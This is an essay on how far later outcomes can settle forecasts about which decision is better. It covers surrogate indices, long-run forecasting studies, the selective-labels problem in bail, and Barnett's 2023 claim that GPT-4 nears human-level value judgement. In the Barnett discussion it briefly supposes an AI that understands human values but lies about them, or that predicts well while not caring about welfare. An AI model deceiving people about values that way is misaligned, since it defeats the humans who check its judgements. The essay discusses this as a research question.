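# Resolving Forecasts of Value by Later Realised Outcomes

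## What can a later outcome settle about an earlier judgement of value?

A value-judgement forecast is a statement, made before the results are in, about how good a decision's outcome will be or which of several options will turn out better. A doctor makes one in recommending a treatment, and a minister makes one in backing a policy. The realised outcome is what people observe to have happened after the decision. People can grade part of what a judge of value does against the realised outcome, as they grade a weather forecast against the next day's weather. How large that part is now matters in practice, because people ask AI systems which of two plans is better and want to know how far to trust the answers.

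In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and its risks, argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released that March, was probably on a path towards an adequate solution of the value identification problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value identification problem* defines this as the part of value alignment concerned with showing an advanced agent which outcomes are valuable and which are not. By "adequate" Barnett meant "about as good as humans". In a note, he said he might be interested in making the prediction precise and betting against anyone who doubted that AI systems would in the near future tell valuable from non-valuable outcomes about as reliably as humans do. He did not find that doubt very credible as of 2023, unless a pause slowed AI progress very soon.

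Barnett had in mind a function whose judgements of outcomes fairly accurately match those of ordinary people, and he thought GPT-4 came close to an average person, at least in text. He argued that a person can ask the model whether an outcome is good or bad and get a usable answer, whereas a system that only understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about what people value.

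Some of Barnett's readers thought the standard too low. One drew a comparison with self-driving cars, saying it is far easier to build something that is mostly right most of the time than something that is reliably not wrong. "About as reliably" could mean an equal average or an equal rate of serious mistakes, and an AI system might match people on average but make more serious mistakes. Barnett asked his critics to name a task of moral judgement that people can do and AI systems would still fail at by, say, 2028. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, suggested training a model only on data from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. The test is whether it comes up unaided with something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that such machines do what people would want if they knew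 more and thought longer. Soares called this only tangentially a test of the ability in dispute. It also does not involve waiting for any outcome, and whether waiting would help depends on what Barnett's claim means.

### Judging outcomes and judging plans

On one reading, the judge receives a full description of an outcome and says how good it is. Barnett discusses Yudkowsky's example of a person who wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building. It is worse for her to get out horribly burned than unhurt, though both outcomes grant the wish as worded. A tester can present such pairs to an AI system and a group of people now and compare their answers. The fire need not happen, because the description already contains everything the judge has to value. The tester does need a standard for a correct answer, which on Barnett's account is ordinary human judgement.

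On another reading, the judge sees a plan, such as the son going in through the back door or waiting for the fire brigade, and has to rate it by the outcomes it will bring. Ranking the possible endings is now the easy part. The judge must also predict which ending each plan is likely to lead to, and later events can show that this prediction was wrong. Waiting for the outcome tests the judgement only on this reading.

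Barnett's wording fits the reading about described outcomes. He writes of a function that gives the value of any outcome, and of asking a future model whether an outcome is good or bad. But the use he has in mind comes closer to judging plans. When asked to be concrete, he accepted, with caveats about engineering detail, a scheme in which a language model grades the immediate results of another AI system's attempts at tasks, and those grades are used to train that system. Immediate results are only the beginning of an outcome. If the attempt was a business plan or a change to a hospital's rota, most of what makes it good or bad won't have happened by the time the grade is due, so the grader has to forecast it.

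Skill at judging how good outcomes are is poor evidence of skill at predicting what a plan will lead to, and vice versa. A judge could hold values that most people would find repellent and still forecast events just as well.

### Probabilities and values

The usual way to write down the value of an option under uncertainty comes from expected utility theory. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The weight on each outcome is the probability that the act will lead to it. In the terms used here:

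forecast value of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the option × value of the outcome)

or, for an option *a* and outcomes *o*, V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*). The probabilities and the values are separate inputs. A companion entry on rivals to the theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists them as distinct components: a utility function that assigns numbers to consequences, and a probability function that assigns numbers between 0 and 1.

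When an outcome occurs, that is direct evidence about its probability, and it supports whoever thought the outcome likely over whoever thought it unlikely. But observing the outcome *o* doesn't tell us its value v(*o*), so somebody has to assign that number.

Barnett's critics relied on a similar asymmetry. A system with false beliefs about astrophysics or economics will make predictions that fail, and its trainers can use those failures to correct it. A system that places no value on human welfare can predict just as well as one that does. One reader objected that training can penalise wrong preferences as readily as wrong beliefs if the trainers fill the training set with examples of the right ones. That seems correct, but the correction then comes from whoever marked the examples, who must already have judged which preferences are right. The objection shows that people can teach values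 to a machine, but not that they can use later events to check those values.

For example, Ann and Ben are advising on an operation that will either succeed or leave the patient as before. Both value the patient's present state at 0 and the certain relief from an available drug at 80, so their numbers are on a common scale. Ann thinks the operation has a 70% chance of success and that success is worth 100. Ben thinks the chance is 35% and that success is worth 200. Both therefore forecast a value of 70 for the operation (0.7 × 100 for Ann, 0.35 × 200 for Ben) and recommend the drug.

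Suppose the patient has the operation anyway and it succeeds. Ann gave success twice the probability that Ben did, so the result favours her probability over his by two to one. A failure would have favoured Ben's by 0.65 to 0.30, or a little over two to one. The result gives no evidence about whether success is worth 100 or 200, because Ann and Ben expected to see the same thing if the operation succeeded.

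Comparing their totals with the result doesn't help either. If the person who settles the matter values success at 100, both forecasts of 70 were 30 too low, and if they value it at 200, both were 130 too low. Because Ann and Ben gave the same total, they tie on any valuation of success, and they would also tie after a failure. The overall forecasts don't show how their judgements differed, so anyone who hopes to learn from outcomes should ask each judge beforehand for the probabilities and the values separately.

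More data do help with the probabilities. Say the hospital's records on many similar patients show a success rate of 70%, and both judges accept it:

| | Value of success | Forecast before the records | Forecast after the records | Advice after the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | 0.70 × 100 = 70 | drug (80) |
| Ben | 200 | 0.35 × 200 = 70 | 0.70 × 200 = 140 | operation |

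Ann and Ben used to agree on the advice. With better evidence, they now agree that the operation has a 70% chance of success, but they disagree on the advice. Ann would choose the operation over the drug only if that chance exceeded 80%, and Ben only if it exceeded 40%. Since 70% lies between these thresholds, a larger set of records would only make the estimate more precise. They agreed earlier because their different estimates of the chance of success happened to offset their different thresholds.

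One objection is that Ben's 200 may depend on a factual belief. Perhaps he expects that patients who recover will go back to work, and Ann does not. In that case the word "success" covers two outcomes, "recovers and works" and "recovers and does not work", and a follow-up survey could settle which is more common. The economist Tyler Cowen has similarly objected that values and beliefs do not separate so easily. This is right in practice. Nobody describes an outcome completely, so some factual disagreement will always affect the numbers that people call values, and observation can settle part of it. But however finely an outcome is described, people can still disagree about how good it is. If Ann and Ben agree on everything that will happen to the patient and still say 100 and 200, no further observation can settle their disagreement.

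In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government built on this division. Voters would express what they want by electing representatives, who would oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact. Speculators would bet in a market on which policies will raise welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines a system that aggregates values with one that aggregates information, and that he wanted to change only the information part.

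Bets in such a market can resolve, meaning that a rule fixed in advance can settle them, because the political process has already chosen what counts as welfare, so the market does not test that choice. A trader who thinks the official measure ignores wildlife, or the old, still makes money by forecasting it. An AI system that led such a market for ten years would have shown great skill at predicting measured welfare, but its opinion on whether the measure was a good one would not have counted. Hanson argues that people who recommend policies because regressions suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to endorse similar advice from markets. That is a fair challenge, but only to people who already accept GDP as the goal.

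The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory names four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. These mostly make forecasts of value harder to resolve. A cautious adviser might prefer a 70% chance of 100 to a 35% chance of 200, although the products are equal, and that caution is another part of the forecast that the patient's recovery neither supports nor undermines. If an adviser says only that the chance is between 30% and 80%, it is harder to show from the records that the forecast was wrong. If two goods cannot readily be compared, there may be no single number to forecast.

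### Good decisions and good results

An ex ante evaluation judges a decision by what people knew before the outcome. An ex post evaluation judges it after they know the outcome. The two can disagree without anyone having made an error, because a decision can be good, meaning the best choice given the evidence and values available at the time, and still have a bad result.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visit to the doctor may catch a disease while it is still easy to treat, or the patient may have paid for nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one check-up in fifty catches a disease early, that an early catch is worth 10,000, and that every visit costs 50. The forecast value of going is 0.02 × 10,000 − 50 = 150, so going is better than staying at home. Afterwards, forty-nine patients in fifty have paid 50 for nothing. An adviser who sent all fifty to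 the doctor looks wrong forty-nine times if someone grades each case separately, even though the group as a whole is 7,500 better off.

Luck can also make a bad decision look good. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still made a bad decision, and a thousand safe arrivals by other drunk drivers would not make it a good decision if the few crashes are bad enough.

Even a clear outcome can leave open whether an earlier judgement of value was a mistake. Scott Alexander, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave 60-40 odds that fluvoxamine, an antidepressant, treats COVID, and argued that doctors should use it because its expected value was positive on those odds. In February 2023 he noted that more recent studies had found that it does not treat COVID. He thought that this "wasn't exactly a mistake", since giving 60-40 odds on something false is not wrong in itself, but he thought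 it was worth acknowledging.

His defence holds up, within limits. If *b* is the net benefit to a patient when the drug works and *c* is the loss in money and side effects when it does not, then at 60-40 the recommendation has positive expected value when 0.6*b* is greater than 0.4*c*, that is, when *b* is more than two thirds of *c*. The later studies settled whether the drug works, but they count only mildly against the forecaster, since someone who had given the opposite odds, 40-60, would have assigned the actual result just one and a half times the probability he did. To show that the recommendation was a bad decision, a critic would have to argue from the evidence available at the time that 60% was too high, or that he had misjudged *b* and *c*.

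Even showing that the 60% was wrong might not discredit the recommendation. At a 20% chance of working, the same recommendation still has positive expected value if *b* is more than four times *c*, which is easy to imagine for a cheap drug with mild side effects and a dangerous disease. So a decision can be defensible despite a poor forecast of the facts. It is defensible because of the ratio of *b* to *c*, and the studies of whether the drug works had no bearing on that valuation.

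Results are still evidence about decisions. If good decisions end badly 30% of the time and bad ones 60% of the time, a bad ending doubles the odds that the decision was bad, and an observer should adjust by that much. (People tend to adjust by more, which is called outcome bias.) But the result is evidence about the decision as a whole. A run of good results from an AI adviser would raise our confidence that something in its judgement is sound, most likely its grasp of cause and effect. We would still need a separate test of whether it values outcomes as people do, such as describing an outcome to it and asking how good that outcome would be.

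So if Barnett's claim is read as saying that the judge rates plans, later outcomes are relevant evidence, but four obstacles make it hard to assess the judge from them. First, the most important consequences may take years to appear, or may continue indefinitely. Second, people observe what followed from the chosen option, but whether it was better than another option also depends on what would have happened had the other been chosen. Third, a single result is one of many that the same decision could have produced, so a poor judge can look good by luck. Fourth, someone must put a value on a result before it can count as better or worse than the forecast, and they must again decide whose values should be used.

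## How long must one wait, and can an earlier measurement stand in?

Nobody can wait for all the consequences of a decision, so whoever sets a value-judgement forecast has to choose a date for assessing the outcomes. The date chosen can determine which option is judged best.

In the 1980s California set up a job-training programme, Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), to help welfare recipients find work. Riverside county urged recipients to take any job they could get, while other counties put more weight on education and training. MDRC, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in six counties, and Hotz, Imbens and Klerman (2006) later compared the two approaches using nine years of records. The jobs-first approach did better in the short term, but training did relatively better in the longer term, so an adviser who had backed "jobs first" would have looked right or wrong depending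 on when the results were checked.

It is more certain that the early lead faded than that it reversed. MDRC randomised people within each county, not between the two approaches, so comparing the approaches requires adjusting for differences between the counties' populations. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2000) concluded only that the jobs-first advantage disappeared in later years.

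The Riverside programme's effect on employment faded over time. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) reports an average effect of 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, 9.5 over the first eighteen and 6.4 over all thirty-six. These averages imply an effect of a little over 3 points in the second half of the nine years, and of about 2 points in the last six quarters.

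Even when people agree on a date, they can measure either the benefit in that year or the total so far, and the two can rank plans differently. Suppose plan A brings a benefit of 10 a year for three years and then nothing, while plan B brings nothing for two years and then 5 a year. If the rule uses the current year's benefit, B is ahead from year four. If it uses the running total, A stays ahead until year eight, when both reach 30. No observation can show which rule is right. A family with rent due this month has good reason to care about the early years. The person who writes the forecast has to choose a rule or ask for separate forecasts for several dates.

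### How a surrogate index works

When the chosen date is far off, researchers often look for a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of a late outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, measure tumour size because deaths take longer to count. Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements into one "surrogate index".

The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment, their background and their early measurements, but not yet the late outcome. The other contains older records with background, early measurements and the late outcome. It need not show who received any treatment. The analyst then works as follows:

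1. In the older records, estimate the late outcome to expect from a person with given early measurements and background. This expected outcome is the surrogate index.
2. In the experiment, use that estimate to predict a late outcome for every person in both arms.
3. Average the predictions in each arm and take the difference.

Writing Y for the late outcome, S for the early measurements and X for background:

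index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], estimated in the older records

estimated long-run effect = average index in the treated arm − average index in the control arm

If the relationship is linear, the estimate is a weighted sum of the short-term effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra maths point goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with one 0.3 points higher. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. Someone has to choose graduation as the goal, but the weights on maths and reading then come from the data, so nobody has to argue about which test matters more.

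### What has to be true

The calculation gives the true long-run effect only under three assumptions. One is *unconfoundedness*, which means that, after allowing for people's backgrounds, who received the treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Random assignment ensures this. The assumption fails if, for example, the keenest job-seekers sign themselves up.

*Surrogacy* means that once an analyst knows a person's early measurements and background, knowing whether they were treated does not improve the prediction of the late outcome. This assumption fails when the treatment affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements miss. Smaller classes may raise adult earnings through social skills that tests do not capture, in which case test scores would understate the benefit. Clickbait raises clicks without raising purchases, so an index built from clicks on informative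 adverts would overrate it. Also measuring time spent on the website would probably reduce this error.

If the other two assumptions hold, the size of this error has a definite form:

true effect − estimate = average of D × r(1 − r) / (q(1 − q))

Here D is the difference in late outcome between treated and untreated people with the same early measurements and background. The chance that a person with those measurements and that background received the treatment is r, and the chance given background alone is q. If the treatment does not affect the early measurements, r equals q, the fraction is 1, and the estimate misses all of D. The fraction falls towards 0 as the measurements can be used to identify more accurately who received the treatment.

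Surrogacy can fail even when a treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements, if an unmeasured cause influences both the measurements and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change to an online service that strongly increases use among subscribers who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those likely to leave. Overall use rises but fewer subscribers stay, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for cases with such unmeasured causes.

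*Comparability* means that early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets. This may not hold across countries, as in a World Bank blog post's example of a training trial in Guatemala whose analysts have to rely on social security data from Mexico. Older data can also differ from newer data from the same place. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers older records of people who later received further investments, which raised their late outcomes. The index attributes that rise to the early measurements, and so overstates the effect of a new treatment.

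Athey and colleagues prove that, with the data split in this way, the assumptions together have no testable implications. An analyst who drops either surrogacy or comparability cannot rule out any size of effect if the outcome can take any value. For a yes-or-no outcome such as employment, the possible range is limited but wide. In Riverside, with six quarters of early data, the effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 without comparability, so in both cases it could be positive or negative.

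### Checks against results that did arrive

A practical way to test the index is to hide the late results of an old experiment and see whether the index recovers them. Athey and colleagues did this with GAIN by setting aside the long-run results for Riverside. They built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who there had received the programme. The true effect on average employment over nine years was 6.4 percentage points.

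| Quarters of early data | Effect read directly from those quarters | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The estimate from a year and a half of data was thus close to the nine-year result, while the plain early reading was nearly twice that result. The plain reading is the simplest case of what companies call an "autosurrogate". *Evaluating for the long term*, a 2026 paper on industry practice, defines this as the short-run effect on a measure, possibly multiplied by a conversion factor, used as an estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure.

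The Riverside match deserves some caution because the researchers could tell that six quarters of data were enough only by comparing the index with the nine-year result. With three quarters, the index was a third too low. Someone evaluating a new programme would have to choose the number of quarters in advance. When the researchers brought back the hidden data, the comparability assumption also failed a direct test at six quarters, though the discrepancy was only about 1 percentage point. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in past studies, which seems the right response to assumptions that nobody can check in a new case.

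Companies have run similar checks over shorter periods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were, after the first month, indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting rules designed to maximise one to six months' revenue directly did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study of experiments at Netflix, concludes that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from running more and shorter tests outweighs the greater reliability of waiting. That conclusion applies to many decisions taken together. A company can accept some wrong decisions in return for speed, but two people betting on a single comparison may not want to accept that risk.

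*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) is the broadest check for social policy. They took nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and estimated each treatment's effect from the late outcomes. They then estimated it again as if only the early outcomes existed, using an index that predicts late outcomes from early ones. They varied the early measurements, the prediction method and the dataset used to build the index. On average, the index underestimated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome across people, whichever estimation method they used. They attribute the shortfall to missing surrogates and to bias in the prediction model.

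Bernard and colleagues suggest treating such estimates as a reasonable lower bound. This fits their nine trials, but clickbait and the hidden causes described above can make estimates too high, so the suggestion is unsafe as a general rule. The direction of the error matters less when comparing two options, because equal errors cancel. But if one option works mainly through channels that nobody measured early, the index will understate that option's value in particular. If two programmes' long-run effects differ by less than 0.05 standard deviations, an average-sized error in only one estimate would be enough to resolve a bet in favour of the wrong programme.

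The index is biased, but its standard errors, which measure imprecision due to sampling, were on average 52% of those from the actual long-run results. If the bias is a constant 0.05 and the long-run estimate has a standard error of σ, the index has the smaller expected squared error when 0.05² + (0.52σ)² < σ², which holds when σ is above about 0.06. The index may therefore come closer to the truth than the late result in a small trial, but not in a large one.

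Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimates how fast accuracy declines, using predictions from the same project. After a correction for bias, the error grew fairly gradually and roughly linearly over horizons of 1 to 20 years. The data could not have revealed much curvature, and they give little guidance about horizons of a century.

### People forecasting long-run effects

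A decision-maker could ask people to forecast the late effect directly instead of using a formula. David Rhys Bernard, the nine-trial paper's first author, tested this too. In his Manifund funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, he noted that most forecasting research concerns the future state of the world. Someone choosing between actions needs to know the difference an action makes, which is what a randomised trial measures.

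For *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard recruited 511 participants, who made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects in seven trials, each with results at least five years after treatment. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. In his report to Manifund, a site that funds charitable projects, Bernard explains that the ranking of the two expert groups depended on the measure. Forecasters beat academics on a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability a person placed on what actually happened. Their central estimates were not significantly closer to the truth, so their advantage was in giving a range. All the groups were overconfident. Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 experienced forecasters he had hoped for, so the results for that group come from few people.

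Neither expert group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Bernard also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the treatment or information about the local setting, but did not find that any of these improved accuracy. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use expert opinion instead of waiting for outcomes, and they are informative partly because the study included benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own work, lists the lack of a baseline among the reasons past long-range forecasts are hard to grade, along with missing probabilities and weak incentives for accuracy.

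Forecasts of research results in general have done better. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 100 projects on an online forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024, 66 of them with results. Participants overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. If a judge is asked only which option is better, overestimating both effects does no harm as long as their order is right.

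### Paying historians to look back

Some outcomes have no useful early measurement. Robin Hanson's *Intellectual Prestige Futures* proposes a market for one of them, the long-run value of a scholar's work. Traders would buy and sell assets tied to individual academics, and each asset would pay according to how historians in the distant future rated that person. Universities and funders could use today's prices when deciding whom to hire or support.

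Hanson accepts that later historians will know our world less well than we do, but he expects them to know much better which lines of thought proved fruitful and to have better tools for tracing influence. They would rank scholars against one another, which is easier than scoring them on an absolute scale. He would also have them ask how influential a person should have been had others listened more fairly, so they would be judging value as well as recording events.

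Compound interest would pay for their time. Hanson says that at 7% a year, the average return on US shares after inflation from 1871 to 2021, one dollar becomes a million in 204 years. The arithmetic is right (1.07 to the power of 204 is about 987,000), but the result is very sensitive to the rate. Over the same period, the dollar grows to about $21,000 at 5% and about $416 at 3%. Hanson mentions taxes as a risk, but war, theft or trustees who spend the money on something else could also deplete the fund.

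A cheaper part of the plan could start now. Hanson proposes having separate teams of historians rank the works of scholars from several centuries ago, then comparing the rankings. If the teams disagreed widely, a payout based on one team's ranking would depend heavily on the choice of team.

### Checking one case in a hundred

Hanson suggests that historians evaluate only a random fraction of people, say 1%, and that the market's estimates be conditional on such an evaluation. With a random audit like this, forecasters don't know which cases historians will examine in full, so they must treat every case as one that may count.

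Suppose a forecaster thinks it 70% likely that historians will rank one scholar above another. Her penalty is the squared difference between her stated probability and the result, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. She expects an average penalty of 0.21 if she states 70% (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.25 if she states 90%. If historians check only 1% of cases, the expected penalties drop to 0.0021 and 0.0025. Stating her true belief of 70% is still best, because checking fewer cases reduces every expected penalty by the same factor.

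Checking only one forecast in 100 also reduces the expected reward for effort. To get as much effort as before, an organiser has to multiply the stakes by 100, which leaves the average payout unchanged but makes each person's payout depend more on luck. The draw must also be random, and the forecaster must not know its result when she commits to her forecasts. If historians chose only famous people, she could be careless about everyone else.

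Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, has proposed a similar arrangement called prediction-augmented evaluation. Forecasters predict what a costly evaluation would find, evaluators carry it out on only some cases, and users rely on the predictions for the rest. Anything can be evaluated this way, including how good a decision turned out to be, so the idea applies directly to forecasts of value.

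An audit preserves incentives better than it produces evidence about a particular judge. If each forecast has a 1% chance of being audited, a judge who makes 50 forecasts has about a 60% chance that none will be checked (0.99 to the power of 50). An audit doesn't shorten the wait, but the organiser can draw the sample once the forecasts are in and return the stakes on all the other cases.

### The price of a distant payout

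Money staked in a market that pays no interest loses value to its owner the longer it stays there. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.05¹⁰, or about $0.61, today, so nobody should pay more than 61 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar then. A reader who treats the price as a probability would think the event only 61% likely.

The distortion affects people who bet against an event as well as those who bet on it, so a reader can't correct the price by simply reversing a discount. If everyone thinks the chance is 50%, buying a "yes" contract makes sense only below 0.50 × 0.61, or about 31 cents. Buying "no" also makes sense only below 31 cents, when "yes" is above 69. If the "yes" price is between 31 and 69 cents, nobody who shares that belief has a financial reason to trade, so a price that is wrong by nearly twenty points can last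 for years.

The obvious remedy is to hold both sides' stakes in an investment that earns the going return and pay the winner the whole fund. Neither side then gives up returns it could have earned elsewhere, and a trader who doesn't mind risk will again pay a price equal to the probability. For a bet over ten years or more, how the stakes are invested matters as much as the wording of the question.

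### When the judge is retired first

An AI judge's developer may replace it long before its forecasts resolve, which is a further difficulty that money does not solve. Barnett based his 2023 claim on GPT-4, and OpenAI has since released several successors. A ten-year forecast recorded from GPT-4 in the month of its release would resolve in March 2033, when hardly anyone will be deciding whether to take its advice. A human adviser also changes over ten years, but is still the same person clients are thinking of hiring again.

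A late result can still be evidence about a forecasting method if developers still train models to weigh options in the same way, or users still elicit and average the models' answers in the same way. The evidence weakens with each change to the rest of the system. For example, a failure in 2033 might be due to a fault that the developer had removed by 2027.

A tester can also ask the new model the old question. The danger is training leakage, where the model recalls the outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) shows how much screening such a test requires. Its author matched public plans for economic studies with the effects that researchers later reported. Of 100 candidate records, 39 papers met the requirements on when the results appear to have first become public and how detailed the plans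 were. The author then looked closely at papers where many forecasts were exactly or almost exactly right, in case the plan had contained pilot results, but acknowledges that some results may still have been in a model's training data.

With a current model and a ten-year question, neither approach gives an answer in time. People may then fall back on the model's record on questions that resolve within a year, which is itself a surrogate. Relying on it assumes that short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy in the new model as it did in the older models or people used for comparison. A model that is good at predicting early signs, such as clicks or first-year employment, would have an excellent short-run record but could still misjudge which programme has the best results in the ninth year.

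## What would have happened under the other choice?

Once everyone agrees on how the chosen option turned out, we can settle a forecast about that option alone, such as "this patient will be alive in five years". We still can't settle a forecast that the operation would do better than the drug, because the patient had only one of them.

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of *potential outcomes*. Y(A) is the value that would follow from option A, and Y(B) is the value that would follow from option B. The effect of choosing A over B is Y(A) − Y(B). Once the doctor chooses A, people can observe Y(A), but Y(B) becomes the counterfactual, the value that would have followed from B. Whether A was better than B depends on both values. Someone who knew every detail of the patient's next five years would know Y(A) exactly but could still only estimate Y(B).

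With many cases, researchers can at least compare averages. If they flip a coin to decide who has the operation, the two groups of patients are alike on average in every other respect, so the difference between their average results estimates the average of Y(A) − Y(B). The GAIN trial measured the effect of job training this way.

Even a perfect trial doesn't show how often A was the better choice. Say 60% of patients recover after the operation and 50% after the drug, in a trial so large that chance plays no part. The operation may cure everyone the drug would have cured, plus another 10% of patients. Or it may cure all of the 50% whom the drug wouldn't have cured, but not 40% whom the drug would have. The data would be the same in both cases, so the operation could have been the better choice for anywhere between 10% and 50% of patients. An organiser can therefore estimate how much value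 a judge's recommendations add on average, but not how many patients she recommended the better treatment for.

### Bail and the missing half of the data

Researchers have studied the missing counterfactual most closely in bail hearings. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by forecasting whether he would come to court if released. The court can check that forecast only if the judge releases him, so a judge who jails a defendant who would have come to court never receives evidence of the mistake.

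Outcome data exist only for the option someone chose, so the sample depends on earlier decisions. This is called the *selective labels* problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors with formally stating it. They studied whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges do, but they had no outcome to check when the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed.

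Lakkaraju and her co-authors got round part of the problem in 2017 by using differences between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes their method, called "contraction", as a heuristic. It starts from the defendants whom a lenient judge released, all of whom have known results. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the analyst removes the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. With invented figures:

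| | Released, per 100 defendants | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 10 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 20 the algorithm ranks riskiest | 70 | 7 |

The last two rows are comparable because the two judges see similar defendants. In both, 70 in 100 people are released, but the algorithm's choice leads to fewer missed court dates. Lakkaraju and her co-authors found, using real cases, that algorithms could outperform some judges.

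The lenient judge jailed ten people, and the comparison leaves out what the algorithm would have done with them. The last row therefore measures the algorithm's performance on top of a lenient judge's decisions. The method also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

A judge who jails more people than the algorithm would may be worse at predicting who will turn up, or may mind missed court dates more, much as Ann demanded a higher chance of success than Ben before she would choose the operation. Matching the release rates removes the second explanation, so the comparison tests only prediction. The table therefore can't show whether it is right to jail 30 people out of 100 and accept 7 missed court dates.

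In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who had an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. This is strong evidence that discretion doesn't usually add useful information, at least for predicting misconduct before trial.

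Judges sometimes know things that the data leave out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group of defendants have identical files, and the judge releases those whose families came to the hearing and jails the rest. Of those released, 10% miss their court date, while 30% of those jailed would have missed theirs. An analyst who sees only the files will put everyone's risk at 10% and conclude that the judge jailed people for no reason. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such private information makes evaluations of algorithms misleading. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still derives only a range of possible answers when the judge sees more than the files contain, and only for particular ways of counting errors. Getting a single answer requires assuming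 that, among people with identical files, release was unrelated to how they would have behaved, and that everyone had some chance of release.

Another approach is to fill in the missing results. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data* reviews one method, which finds cases that several decision-makers would all reject and records a bad outcome for them. That may be sensible for training a model but is a poor way to compare AI with people, because an AI system that disagreed with the human consensus would be wrong by definition. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of filling in missing results depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

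### Letting a coin decide

Researchers can seldom randomise the decisions people care about most, but the economist Steven Levitt found a way to do it with volunteers. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website he set up in January 2013, where people struggling with a decision could let a virtual coin settle it. The decisions included quitting a job, ending a relationship, going back to school and dyeing one's hair. The site produced 22,511 usable tosses in about a year. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, and also surveyed a friend or relative where the participant had named one.

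Two months after the coin toss, about 63% of those who replied had acted in line with it, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Heads, which in Levitt's account means "make the change", raised the share of people who did so by 25 percentage points. For decisions that independent raters considered important, the increase was 11 points.

Levitt could have compared the happiness of people who changed with that of people who did not. Six months after an important decision, those who had made the change were about 1 point happier. But the people who changed also differed in age, income and education, and probably in ways that no survey records. The toss did not depend on any of this, so he used it to estimate the effect of the change itself:

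effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, this came to 2.15 points at six months, with a standard error of 0.65. At two months, the estimate was 0.55 with a standard error of 0.50, so there was no clear effect. For less important decisions, the estimates were close to zero at both dates. The article calls the happiness scale seven-point in some places and ten-point in another, but average answers slightly above 7 are possible only on the ten-point scale.

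These results bear on value-judgement forecasts because someone who is torn between two options values them about equally. If torn people judge well, they should on average do equally well either way, but Levitt's participants did better when they changed. He concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. No single participant's experience could have supported this conclusion, because it concerns the judgement of the whole group.

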